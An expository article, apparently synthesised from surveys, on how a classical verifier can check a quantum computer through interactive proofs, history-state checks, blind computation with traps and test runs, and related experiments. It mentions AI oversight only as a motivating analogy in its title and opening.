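# Classical verification of quantum computation and what it suggests for overseeing stronger AI

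## The problem of checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

Classical verification of quantum computation is the study, within theoretical computer science, of how an ordinary computer can check the results of a quantum computer. A quantum computer uses quantum mechanics to process information, and for some problems it needs exponentially fewer steps than the best classical methods anyone has found. An ordinary computer is too weak to check its answers to those problems by repeating the calculation. Researchers have therefore designed question-and-answer protocols that let a weak machine catch a strong one giving a wrong result. Some people see these protocols as a model for how humans could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

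The answers to some problems can be checked without a protocol. Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer find the prime factors of a large number efficiently, which no known classical method can do, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. As Aaronson pointed out in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, the person checking does not have to believe in quantum mechanics or even know what it is.

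Factoring is a limited test, though. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations*, imagine a company called Q-Wave that wants to convince a customer it has built a quantum computer of 100 qubits. Such a machine is too big to simulate, but a classical computer could factor any number it could, so factoring would not show that the machine is quantum. A correct factorisation also gives a customer little assurance about other computations, such as approximating the Jones polynomial (a quantity from knot theory whose approximation is as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently). Experimenters face the same problem even when no one is dishonest, because their own machines may be faulty.

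For most quantum computations, nobody knows of a short certificate that an ordinary computer could check, as it can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. One example is the forrelation problem. The input is a pair of functions f and g, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every string of n bits. The task is to decide whether g correlates strongly with the Fourier transform of f (at least 0.9) or hardly at all (at most 0.1), given that one of the two holds. A quantum computer can decide this with a single evaluation of each function. Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that no short classical certificate is enough to verify the answer if f and g are black boxes, meaning that one can only feed in strings and read off values. Vidick (2020) notes, however, in *Verifying Quantum Computations at Scale* that nobody has yet found explicit functions for which the problem provably stays this hard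 when their full description is available.

### Qubits and the two measurements

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Its state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers, called amplitudes, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. When both amplitudes are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. A register of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so classical simulation quickly becomes infeasible as n grows. Vidick puts the limit for simulating a nontrivial experiment with photons at roughly 80 photons.

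Nobody can read a qubit's amplitudes α and β directly. One can only measure the qubit, which changes its state. A measurement in the standard basis, or Z basis, returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the matching state, |0⟩ or |1⟩. A measurement in the Hadamard basis, or X basis, has the outcomes |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and also leaves the qubit in the state that matches the outcome.

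Making one of these two measurements can destroy the information the other would have given. Take a qubit in the state |0⟩. A Z measurement always gives 0, while an X measurement gives + or − with equal probability. If the X measurement gives +, the qubit is now in the state |+⟩, and a later Z measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. No procedure extracts both answers from one qubit. Measuring a quantum computer's intermediate state to check its work can therefore spoil the final result. Vidick notes that, for the same reason, it is unclear whether tests of the separate components can be combined into a guarantee about the whole computer.

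Two qubits can also be entangled, meaning that neither has a state of its own. The standard example is the Bell pair, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If two people hold one qubit each and both measure in the Z basis, each sees a random bit, and the two bits always agree. The same is true if both measure in the X basis.

A quantum computation here means a circuit, which is a list of gates that each act on one or two qubits. The machine applies these gates to a register of qubits that all start in the state |0⟩, then measures one output qubit in the Z basis to give a yes or no answer.

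### Interactive proofs

Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by the resources needed to solve them. BPP contains the problems a classical computer can solve in polynomial time using random bits, with an error probability of at most 1/3. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. BQP is defined similarly for quantum circuits, whose output qubit must read 1 with probability at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes, so the exact fractions do not matter.

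A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short witness that a classical computer can check in polynomial time, and no false claim has one. QMA is the quantum counterpart, in which the witness is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. Alexei Kitaev proved that quantum computations have quantum witnesses of this kind, but an ordinary computer has no quantum memory to hold them. Complexity theorists also strongly believe that some problems in BQP are outside NP, and so lack short classical witnesses. Aharonov and colleagues point out that even a problem in both BQP and NP may be hard to check, because a quantum computer that can decide the answer may still be unable to find the witness.

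Interaction makes the check possible. In an interactive proof, a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins exchanges messages with a more powerful, untrusted prover. In the quantum setting, "the prover" means the device together with whoever built or operates it, and errors count the same as lies. Completeness requires that, when the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. This prover, which follows the protocol's instructions, is called the honest prover. Soundness requires that, when the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

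Aaronson and Quantum Frontiers' *The Quantum Wave in Computing* both use the example of two networks of points and lines, G and H. The prover claims that they differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Trying every relabelling takes exponential time, and there is no obvious short proof that none of them works. The verifier therefore picks G or H by a secret coin toss, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover, which must name the original network. If G and H differ in structure, a strong enough prover always answers correctly. If they differ only in their labels, their shuffled copies look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. It then passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability of about one in a million.

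This example works because the verifier's coin is secret. A verifier with no randomness would gain nothing from talking, since the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as an ordinary NP witness. Oddly, as Aaronson remarks, the verifier ends up convinced but has no document that would convince anyone else.

The soundness condition above must hold even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power, and computer scientists call a protocol a proof only if it meets this condition. An argument meets a weaker condition, under which a successful dishonest strategy may exist as long as no machine running in (quantum) polynomial time can carry it out. Arguments therefore rest on an assumption that some particular problem is hard, and nobody knows how to prove assumptions of that kind.

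### The prover that IP = PSPACE requires

Interactive proofs can be used to check a very wide range of problems. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are equal, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

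BQP lies inside PSPACE. The probability that a quantum circuit outputs 1 is a sum of exponentially many complex numbers, each a product of entries from the matrices that describe the gates. A classical computer can add these numbers one at a time, which takes exponential time but little memory. Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a classical verifier, so every problem in BQP has one too, which appears to solve the checking problem.

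The reason is how such a proof checks a large sum, which Vidick illustrates with a toy version. Let P(y, z) be a polynomial over the integers modulo a large prime p, with degree at most d in each variable, and suppose the verifier wants the sum S of P over all p² pairs (y, z).

1. The prover sends a value for S and a polynomial Q(z) in one variable, which ought to equal the sum of P(y, z) over all y.
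2. The verifier adds up Q(z) over all z and checks that the total is S.
3. The verifier picks a random value z*, adds up P(y, z*) over all y by itself, and checks that the total is Q(z*).

Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a false Q passes the last step with probability at most d/p. The verifier does about p steps of work instead of p². With m variables, the verifier fixes one at random in each round of interaction, and its work falls from about pᵐ steps to about mp.

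The prover still has to compute the enormous sums to produce the polynomials, which can take pᵐ steps in the m-variable version. A quantum computer has no obvious advantage at this. It can estimate the probability of a 1 by running the circuit many times, but the protocol requires the sum itself, essentially exactly, along with the partial sums from later rounds. As far as anyone knows, the honest prover needs close to the full power of PSPACE, which most researchers think goes far beyond BQP. So although the protocol is sound against any cheating prover, it is useless here because no quantum computer could do the honest prover's work. Vidick reports very little progress in reducing that work.

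### Gottesman's question

What one wants is a doubly efficient protocol: the verifier does much less work than the computation takes, and the honest prover does little more. Daniel Gottesman asked at a conference in February 2004 whether one exists for quantum computation. A careful modern statement is IQOQI's *Single-prover interactive proofs for quantum computations*, an entry in a catalogue of open quantum problems. For every problem in BQP, is there a protocol between a classical polynomial-time verifier and a single prover such that

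- when the answer is yes, a prover running in quantum polynomial time can convince the verifier with high probability, and
- when the answer is no, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does, even if its computing power is unlimited?

Taking only yes answers loses nothing, since the opposite of a BQP problem is also in BQP and a prover can claim that instead.

Umesh Vazirani asked a more philosophical version of the question in 2007. Scientists test a theory by computing a prediction and comparing it with an experiment, so is quantum mechanics falsifiable for large systems if its predictions there take exponential time to compute? Dorit Aharonov and Vazirani answer in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) that the usual method does fail for such systems, but that interactive experiments can take its place. Shor's algorithm is already a small instance, because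 anybody can check its output even though nobody can predict it. The Quantum Frontiers post is more cautious about what verification establishes. The protocol it describes assumes quantum mechanics and tests whether a device did the intended computation. The guarantee would not hold if the device had powers beyond quantum mechanics.

Aaronson made the question famous in October 2007 with a joke prize of 25 dollars for settling whether a quantum computer can always convince a sceptic like Stephen Wolfram of its answers. Wolfram, who doubts that quantum mechanics is exactly true, had just awarded a student 25,000 dollars for a proof about a very small Turing machine. Aaronson would pay 25 dollars for a protocol, and another 25 for an oracle (a black box that all parties can query but none can look inside) relative to which no protocol exists. He did not ask for a proof that no protocol exists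 in the real world, because that would also prove the much bigger result that PSPACE contains problems no classical computer can solve in polynomial time. If it contained none, the sceptic could do the quantum computation unaided. Aaronson guessed that a protocol exists in the real world but not relative to every oracle. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the second half of that guess by constructing an oracle relative to which no protocol exists.

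In *Amazing progress on longstanding open problems* (2018), a post on his blog Shtetl-Optimized, Aaronson writes that he awarded partial prizes of 12.50 dollars each to two groups whose verifiers were classical except for handling single qubits. One group was Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban, and the other was Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi. He promised the full prize to Urmila Mahadev, if her result held up, for a protocol with a wholly classical verifier. Her protocol relies on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret vector from noisy linear equations.

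Whether that settles the question depends on how it is worded. Aaronson asked for a prover in BQP and a verifier in BPP, but did not say how powerful a cheating prover the verifier must withstand. Mahadev's protocol is an argument, which his version allows. IQOQI counts it as a partial result because its entry requires soundness against every prover, and Mantri (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy*, still treats that version as open. All the positive answers so far give the verifier a few qubits, a second prover (an approach due to Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Vazirani), or cryptography. The table lists these alongside the case of Gottesman's question that is still open. In every row, the verifier trusts its own classical computer, and "known" means that a protocol is known in which honest provers run in quantum polynomial time.

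| Setting | What else the verifier trusts | What it assumes about dishonest provers | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly quantum verifier, one prover | Its own equipment for preparing or measuring a few qubits at a time | No limit on computing power | Proofs for all of BQP |
| Classical verifier, two entangled provers | The separation between the provers | They cannot communicate; no limit on computing power | Proofs for all of BQP |
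| Classical verifier, one prover, cryptography | The hardness of learning with errors, even for quantum computers | They run in quantum polynomial time | An argument for all of BQP |
| Classical verifier, one prover, no cryptography | Nothing | No limit on computing power | Proofs for particular problems only; by the result of Bouland and colleagues, no protocol for all of BQP can work relative to every oracle |

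## A verifier who can measure single qubits

Suppose the verifier's only quantum equipment is a device that receives a qubit, measures it in the Z or X basis, and discards it. The device has no quantum memory and applies no gates. With it, the verifier can check any computation in BQP, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The prover encodes the whole run of a circuit in one quantum state, and the verifier checks that state by measuring two qubits at a time.

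### The history state

An ordinary computation leaves a record that anyone can check in small pieces. The record lists the value on every wire after every gate, and the whole record is correct if each gate's outputs are right for its inputs.

The obvious quantum version, which places snapshots of the register side by side, fails because small checks on entangled snapshots could miss a complete change of state, as Vidick explains. The snapshots would be |ψ₀⟩, |ψ₁⟩, …, |ψ_T⟩, where |ψ_t⟩ is the state after t gates. For example, a measurement on all n qubits can perfectly distinguish (|0…0⟩ + |1…1⟩)/√2 from (|0…0⟩ − |1…1⟩)/√2, but any measurement on fewer than n qubits gives the same statistics for both.

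Kitaev, building on an idea of the physicist Richard Feynman, put the snapshots in superposition instead. The history state of a circuit with gates U₁, …, U_T is

|η⟩ = (|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T⟩|ψ_T⟩)/√(T+1).

The first register is a clock that labels the snapshots and makes two of them easy to compare. In the state (|0⟩|a⟩ + |1⟩|b⟩)/√2, an X measurement of the clock qubit always gives + if |a⟩ and |b⟩ are the same, and gives + half the time if they are orthogonal. A check on gate t compares |ψ_t⟩ with U_t|ψ_{t−1}⟩ in this way. The clock normally stores time t as t ones followed by T−t zeros, so that each check involves only a few clock qubits.

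*Post hoc verification of quantum computation* (Fitzsimons and Hajdušek, 2015) describes how an honest prover can prepare this state with little more work than the original circuit takes. The prover puts the clock into an equal superposition of all the times, then applies each gate only in the branches where the clock has reached it.

### Energy as a failure rate

A local Hamiltonian is a weighted sum of checks, H = w₁P₁ + … + w_mP_m. Each check P_j involves only a few qubits and gives 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Physicists use Hamiltonians to describe the energy of a system. If the weights add up to one, the energy of a state is the probability that it fails a check chosen at random according to the weights.

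Kempe, Kitaev and Regev (2008), in *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem*, write out the checks for a circuit:

- The input checks fail if the clock reads 0 and a qubit that should start as |0⟩ is |1⟩.
- The gate checks fail with some probability if snapshot t is not U_t applied to snapshot t−1.
- The output check fails if the clock reads T and the output qubit is 0.

A clock made of ones and zeros also needs checks that no 0 stands directly to the left of a 1.

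If the circuit outputs 1 with probability close to 1, its history state has energy close to zero, because the state always passes the clock, input and gate checks and almost never fails the output check.

Now suppose the claim is false and the circuit nearly always outputs 0. Only the true history passes all the other checks, and it nearly always fails the output check when the clock reads T, so a state that passes the output check must be able to fail another one. A dishonest prover does best by keeping the true snapshots but shrinking the amplitudes of the late ones, so that the clock rarely reads T, gradually enough that each gate check rarely fails.

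*Detailed Analysis of Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Mappings* (Watson, 2019) calculates how low this can bring the energy. If every check has weight one and the clock has L settings, the lowest energy for a false claim is 1 − cos(π/(2L)), up to an exponentially small error. For large L this is about 1.23/L², which is always above zero.

### Checks that use only X and Z

A gate check can involve three clock qubits and two others, and in the form above it needs a joint measurement, but the verifier can only measure qubits separately. *Realizable Hamiltonians for universal adiabatic quantum computers* (Biamonte and Love, 2007) shows how to rewrite the checks. It uses circuits built from gates that have only real entries and are their own inverses, which are enough for any quantum computation. Every check then expands into products of X and Z measurements on different qubits.

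Some of those products still involve three or more qubits. To shorten them, researchers use gadgets, which are extra qubits that a large penalty holds close to |0⟩. The slight disturbance of these qubits approximates the effect of the longer product, so the Hamiltonian contains only products on one or two qubits. In Biamonte and Love's gadget, keeping the error to ε requires a penalty that grows as 1/ε³.

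Apart from a constant, the result is a sum H = Σ d_S S, where each S is a product such as Z₁X₄ and each d_S is a real number. To measure Z₁X₄, the verifier measures qubit 1 in Z and qubit 4 in X, writes +1 for an outcome of 0 or + and −1 for an outcome of 1 or −, and multiplies the two numbers. The state passes if the product and d_S have opposite signs.

When the checks are split up like this, a state that would always pass a whole check can fail one of its pieces, so even an honest prover sometimes fails, as Morimae, Nagaj and Schuch (2015) point out in *Quantum proofs can be verified using only single qubit measurements*. The verifier has to distinguish a failure rate of at most a, for an honest prover with a true claim, from a rate of at least b, for any prover with a false one. The difference b − a is the energy gap.

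### The post hoc protocol

Fitzsimons and Hajdušek were the first to turn this into a way of checking a quantum computation after it has finished. Their protocol divided the history state among five provers. The protocol in *Post hoc verification with a single prover* (Morimae and Fitzsimons, 2016) needs only one. The survey *Verification of quantum computation* (2017) credits Hangleiter and colleagues with independently having the same idea. The one-prover protocol works as follows.

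1. Both parties compute the products S and the numbers d_S from the circuit, which takes only classical computing.
2. The prover runs the circuit, announces the answer and prepares the lowest-energy state of H.
3. The verifier secretly draws one product S, with probability proportional to the size of d_S.
4. The prover sends the state one qubit at a time. The verifier measures the one or two qubits that appear in S and discards the others unmeasured.
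5. The verifier records a pass or a fail.
6. The two repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh copies of the state. The verifier accepts if the share of failures is below the midpoint between a and b.

If the prover answers "no" instead, both parties add a gate that flips the output qubit and use the same procedure. Fitzsimons and Hajdušek also cover computations that output a string. The prover claims that the circuit produces a particular string with high probability, and a larger circuit tests the claim by running the original several times and counting how often the string appears.

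In this protocol, only the prover sends messages. Earlier protocols required interaction during the computation, and nearly all also hid the computation from the prover. Here the prover knows which circuit it is running, and the only secret is which check the verifier will make.

To prove soundness, let ρ be the state the verifier receives, and scale H so that ρ fails with probability Tr(Hρ). This probability is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of H, so it is at least the smallest one. If the claim is false, the smallest eigenvalue is at least b, so every state fails with probability at least b, regardless of how the prover prepared it or how much computing power the prover had.

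A dishonest prover might also entangle the copies with one another. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation*, a student report by Banerjee and Gupta, works out the number of copies by treating the rounds as independent, an assumption that entanglement could violate. The conclusion still holds, because whatever happened in the earlier rounds, the next copy is in some quantum state and fails with probability at least b.

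### One gate, written out

For example, a circuit might have a single qubit that starts as |0⟩ and one NOT gate, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The prover correctly claims that the output is 1. One clock qubit is enough, and the history state is the Bell pair (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2, with the clock written first.

The input check fails if the clock reads 0 and the other qubit is 1, and the output check fails if the clock reads 1 and the other qubit is 0. Together they fail exactly when Z measurements of the two qubits disagree. The gate check for a NOT fails exactly when X measurements disagree. With equal weights,

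H = ½ · (I − ZZ)/2 + ½ · (I − XX)/2,

where I stands for the constant 1. The verifier tosses a coin, measures both qubits in Z or both in X, and records a pass if the results agree. A Bell pair always passes, so its energy is 0.

Now replace the NOT with a gate that does nothing, and let the prover still claim that the output is 1. The Z check stays the same, but the gate check now requires an X measurement of the clock qubit alone to give +. The prover has several options:

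| State the prover sends | Passes the Z check | Passes the gate check | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true history, (\|0⟩ + \|1⟩)\|0⟩/√2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| A Bell pair | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| The best compromise, (cos(π/8)\|0⟩ + sin(π/8)\|1⟩)\|0⟩ | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

The compromise, which gives the later snapshot a smaller amplitude, fails 14.6% of the time, and no state fails less often. Watson's formula gives 0.293 for a clock with two settings, which is twice as much because its weights add up to two instead of one, as they do here.

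An honest prover never fails in this example, so the verifier can require every copy to pass. With 30 copies, the verifier accepts a false claim less than 1% of the time.

Larger circuits are harder to verify because honest provers fail some checks too. Suppose an honest prover fails 40.0% of the checks and the best dishonest one fails 40.1%, an energy gap of 1/1000. Over N copies, chance alone moves the observed failure rate by about 0.5/√N, so to see a difference of 1/1000 the verifier needs on the order of 1/gap² copies, or a million. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such fluctuations, the chance of a wrong decision is at most exp(−N × gap²/2). About 9.2 million copies keep it below 1%, and about 28 million keep it below one in a million. In his summary of the protocol, Vidick calls for on the order of 1/gap⁴ copies, which is safe but far more than necessary.

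### Where the protocol breaks down

The gap shrinks quickly as circuits grow. A false claim has a total energy of about 1.23/L², and the verifier samples one of roughly L checks, so the difference in failure rates is on the order of 1/L³. The number of copies needed then grows roughly as L⁶. A circuit of nine gates on one qubit has ten clock settings and eleven checks. Watson's formula gives it a total energy of 0.0123, or about 1/900 per check. Even this circuit, which anyone could simulate by hand, has a gap close to the 1/1000 in the example, and the gadgets can shrink it further.

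Better mathematics has helped only a little. Kitaev's original proof guaranteed that a false claim has a total energy of at least the order of 1/L³, and later work improved this to 1/L². *Analysis and limitations of modified circuit-to-Hamiltonian constructions* (2016) shows that, for a clock that runs in a line, giving some time steps more amplitude than others cannot improve on 1/L². Kempe and colleagues keep the total energy of a false claim above a constant by giving some checks very large weights, but this does not help a verifier who samples checks by weight, because the total weight grows too.

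Morimae and Fitzsimons suggest that the verifier could get more from each copy by measuring every qubit and using the results for many checks at once. Morimae and colleagues describe a different approach, in which the prover sends a large entangled state and the verifier carries out the computation by measuring the qubits one by one. In randomly chosen rounds, the verifier tests the state instead. An honest prover always passes those tests, but the verifier needs measurements other than X and Z, and the number of copies still grows polynomially.

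For a BQP problem, the prover can make all these copies by preparing the state repeatedly. The protocol also works for QMA problems, but the prover may be unable to produce the witness for one, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In the version in *Classical zero-knowledge arguments for quantum computations* (2019), the prover therefore starts with many copies of the lowest-energy state.

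Noise is a problem even when nobody cheats. If the gap is 1/1000, hardware faults that add one failure per thousand checks make an honest prover fail as often as the best dishonest one.

The verifier also has to trust its measuring device completely. If the device leaked the choice of check before the prover sent the qubits, the prover in the do-nothing circuit could send |0⟩|0⟩ for the Z check and |+⟩|0⟩ for the gate check, and it would pass every round with a false claim. The soundness proof needs one state fixed before the prover learns which check it faces.

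An ordinary computer can easily simulate a single qubit, but Vidick says the device still matters because receiving real qubits, one after another, guarantees that a quantum state exists. A verifier who only reads numbers from the prover has no such guarantee. Mahadev's protocol uses cryptography to provide that guarantee while the prover does the measuring.

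## A verifier who can prepare single qubits

The verifier can also send qubits to the prover instead of receiving them. Its only quantum equipment is then a source that prepares single qubits, and after sending them it exchanges only ordinary bits with the prover. As in post hoc verification, the verifier needs no quantum memory, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. But here the verifier hides the computation itself as well as its choice of check, and mixes in tasks whose answers it already knows. A prover that cannot tell these tasks from the real computation cannot choose to cheat only on the real computation.

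This approach grew out of work on privacy. If quantum computers are few and remote, customers will rent time on them and may not want to reveal what they are calculating. In an early scheme by Andrew Childs, the customer encrypted qubits and passed them back and forth for every gate. The scheme required a quantum memory and could not detect deliberate errors. *Universal Blind Quantum Computation* (Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2008) removed the need for a memory.

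### Blind computation

Their protocol uses measurement-based quantum computing. The machine starts with a grid of qubits in the state |+⟩ and entangles neighbours with a controlled-Z gate, which multiplies the amplitude by −1 when both qubits are 1. It then measures the qubits one at a time. A measurement at angle φ has the two outcomes (|0⟩ ± e^{iφ}|1⟩)/√2, so angle zero is the ordinary X measurement. Each measurement passes the state on to neighbouring qubits and rotates it by an amount that depends on φ, so the list of angles acts as the program. The outcomes are random, but each has a known effect on the state, and adjusting later angles corrects for it.

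In the blind version, the verifier and the prover divide this work.

1. For each position in the grid, the verifier picks a secret angle θ from the eight multiples of 45° and sends a qubit in the state |+_θ⟩ = (|0⟩ + e^{iθ}|1⟩)/√2.
2. The prover entangles the qubits in a fixed brickwork pattern, which is the same for every computation of a given size.
3. For each qubit in turn, the verifier works out the angle φ that the program requires, tosses a secret coin r (0 or 1), and sends the prover the angle δ = φ + θ + r × 180°.
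4. The prover measures at δ and reports the outcome. The verifier flips it if r = 1.

Suppose the program requires φ = 45° for a single qubit, ignoring its neighbours. Without hiding, the qubit would be in the state |+⟩, and a measurement at 45° would give 0 with probability cos²(22.5°), or 85.4%. If the verifier draws θ = 90° and r = 1, it sends δ = 45° + 90° + 180° = 315°. The prover then measures a qubit rotated by 90° at an angle of 315°, a difference of 225°, so it sees 0 with probability cos²(112.5°), or 14.6%, and 1 with probability 85.4%. The verifier flips the outcome and gets 0 with probability 85.4%, as the program required. This still works when the qubits are entangled, because rotating by θ and applying controlled-Z give the same result in either order.

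The prover has seen the number 315° and one qubit. If φ is 45°, the qubit's angle is 270° (for r = 0) or 90° (for r = 1). If φ is 0°, the angle is 315° or 135°. Every possible φ leaves two equally likely angles 180° apart, and an even mixture of the two states gives the same measurement statistics for every such pair. Therefore, the instruction and the qubit together carry no information about φ. The prover learns only the dimensions of the grid, which limit the size of the computation.

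### Traps

Even if the computation is hidden from the prover, it can make the answer wrong by flipping a few outcomes at random. To detect this, Broadbent and colleagues suggested adding trap wires to the circuit in random places, one for each working qubit. Each carries a 0 or a 1 that only the verifier knows. If the prover's interference affects a classical output, a trap exposes it with probability at least 1/2. The verifier repeats the computation s times with new trap positions and accepts only if every trap is correct and all the answers agree. The verifier then accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2⁻ˢ, which is below 1% for seven repetitions.

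Their argument was only a sketch, and it did not cover the most general dishonest prover, as two of them later acknowledged. In *Unconditionally Verifiable Blind Quantum Computation* (2012), Fitzsimons and Kashefi gave a full proof for a version whose traps are single qubits. To make a trap, the verifier surrounds a qubit with dummy qubits, each randomly |0⟩ or |1⟩. A controlled-Z with |0⟩ does nothing, and one with |1⟩ adds 180° to the neighbour's angle, which the verifier allows for in advance. The trap therefore stays unentangled, and the verifier can predict its outcome. The prover's report on a trap must equal r. For example, if θ = 90° and r = 1, the verifier sends δ = 270°, and an honest prover always reports 1. Traps, dummies and working qubits all look to the prover like random qubits with random instructions.

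One of m qubits, chosen at random, is a trap. The prover may do anything, including entangling all the qubits with its own memory. But averaged over the verifier's secrets, any such strategy has the same effect on a classical output as choosing outcomes by some random rule and flipping them. The prover must flip at least one outcome to change the answer, and the trap's outcome is among those flipped with probability at least 1/m. The prover's chance of changing the answer undetected is therefore at most 1 − 1/m, which is 99.9% for 1,000 qubits.

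Repetition lowers the prover's chance of escaping detection, but slowly. If the correct computation always gives the same answer, the verifier can again require all k runs to agree. The prover then has to cheat in every run, and it escapes detection with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. With 1,000 qubits, the verifier needs about 4,600 runs to get this bound below 1%.

Encoding the computation reduces the prover's chance of escaping detection much faster. Suppose a fraction c of the qubits are traps, and the computation uses an error-correcting code that repairs or exposes any error on fewer than d qubits. To corrupt the result, the prover now has to flip at least d outcomes, so its chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − c)ᵈ. If a third of the qubits are traps and d = 12, this bound is 0.8%.

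This requires a much larger state. If the encoded computation needs N qubits, the final protocol of Fitzsimons and Kashefi uses 3N(3N + 1)/2 qubits, or about 4.5 million for N = 1,000. The trap positions also partly depend on one another, which weakens the bound to (2/3)^(2d/5), with the exponent rounded up, where d is now a parameter that sets the strength of the code. The bound first falls below 1% at d = 28.

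### Test runs instead of traps

Broadbent (2018), in *How to Verify a Quantum Computation*, found a simpler way that needs neither encoding nor traps inside the computation. The verifier encrypts each qubit by applying a bit flip, a sign flip, both or neither at random, and keeps a record of its choices as the key. It then secretly picks one of three runs with equal probability:

- In a computation run, the qubits start as |0⟩ and the prover carries out the circuit.
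- In an X-test run, the qubits start as |0⟩ and the gates have no overall effect, so the output must be 0.
- In a Z-test run, the qubits start as |+⟩ and the gates again have no overall effect. The verifier ignores the output and checks only intermediate results.

The prover performs the same operations in all three. The CNOT gate flips a second qubit when the first is 1. It leaves |0⟩|0⟩ and |+⟩|+⟩ unchanged, so applying it doesn't disturb the test runs. The T gate, which rotates a qubit by 45°, needs an auxiliary qubit from the verifier. The prover applies a CNOT to the auxiliary qubit and the data qubit, measures the data qubit, and receives one bit that determines whether it makes a further 90° rotation. The auxiliary qubit then becomes the data qubit. This procedure applies a T gate if the verifier prepared the auxiliary qubit with a 45° rotation, but leaves the data unchanged if the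 verifier prepared |0⟩ or |+⟩, as the test requires. The auxiliary qubits are encrypted, so the prover can't tell them apart.

Broadbent proves that the prover cannot distinguish the runs by imagining a verifier that sends halves of Bell pairs, along with random bits, and chooses the run only after the prover has finished, by deciding how to measure its own halves. The real protocol is equivalent to measuring those halves earlier. This does not change what the prover sees, so the prover cannot distinguish the runs there either.

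An honest prover with a true claim always passes the tests and passes a computation run with probability at least 2/3, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 8/9. For a false claim, let h be the probability that the prover's interference flips an outcome that matters. Each such flip shows up in at least one of the two kinds of test, so a test run exposes the prover with probability at least h/2. If the prover does not interfere, a computation run rejects the false claim with probability at least 2/3. The overall chance of rejection is at least

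(2/3)(h/2) + (1/3)(2/3)(1 − h) = 2/9 + h/9.

The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 7/9. The gap between this bound and 8/9 is 1/9 for a circuit of any size, whereas in post hoc verification the gap shrinks roughly as the inverse cube of the circuit's length. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 750 runs keep the chance of a wrong decision below 1%, and the work in each run grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

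An older approach, by Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban, requires more of the verifier, who needs a fixed-size quantum computer with a memory. The verifier encodes the input with a quantum authentication code, which spreads each qubit over several others in a way that depends on a secret key. The prover then computes on the encoded qubits with the verifier's guidance. Because the prover doesn't have the key, it is unlikely to be able to change the data without producing an invalid encoding, which the verifier checks for. Broadbent reports that the original paper only sketched the proof of soundness for the interactive case, and that a full proof followed from later work on a different cryptographic task. Mahadev became a co-author for the expanded 2017 version. Broadbent's own protocol can be seen as a very basic form of computing on authenticated data.

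### Experiments

The first experiments used photons. In *Experimental verification of quantum computations* (2013), the experimenters had few qubits, so they mixed separate trap runs with the computation runs instead of fitting many traps into one large state. The prover could not distinguish the two kinds of run. A serious weakness of all-photon systems is that photons get lost, so experimenters keep only the attempts in which enough of them arrive. This selection requires far more attempts as the computation grows, and it can also compromise security.

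Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons*, avoided the problem by giving the prover a memory. Their prover is a trap that holds one strontium ion and one calcium ion. The strontium ion emits a photon entangled with it, which travels through an optical fibre to the verifier. The verifier measures the photon's polarisation, which puts the ion into a state |+_θ⟩ whose angle only the verifier knows. This uses the Bell-pair idea from Broadbent's proof to prepare qubits. If a photon is lost, the two sides try again. The calcium ion stores the state of the computation while the strontium ion prepares the next qubit.

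The team ran computations of one and two steps, which rotate a single qubit. They estimated that the prover could learn 0.031 bits per step about the verifier's secrets, mostly because of mismatched electronic delays, and that matching the delays would reduce this to about 0.001. The test outcomes were wrong 20.1% of the time on the first qubit and 9.5% on the second. From these results, Drmota and colleagues calculated that about 18% of test rounds would fail for a two-qubit computation, which is below the 25% that their protocol can tolerate. They predicted that 24,000 rounds, including 14,400 tests, would reduce the chances of accepting a wrong result and of rejecting an honest prover to one in 100,000 each. With three qubits, there were too many errors for verification. The experiment showed that the hardware was good enough to verify a two-qubit computation, which anyone could simulate,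 but the team did not carry out a complete verification.

Later experiments have extended blind computation to other hardware. *Universal distributed blind quantum computing with solid-state qubits* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, uses a building block that can apply any of a universal set of gates to two qubits while hiding which one it applies. *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (2026) uses superconducting circuits. Traps work only if the computation is hidden, but hiding it does not verify anything on its own. *Hardware requirements for trapped-ion based verifiable blind quantum computing* (2024) simulates a five-qubit computation over a longer distance, with the verifier 50 km from the prover.

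### Noise and the trusted source

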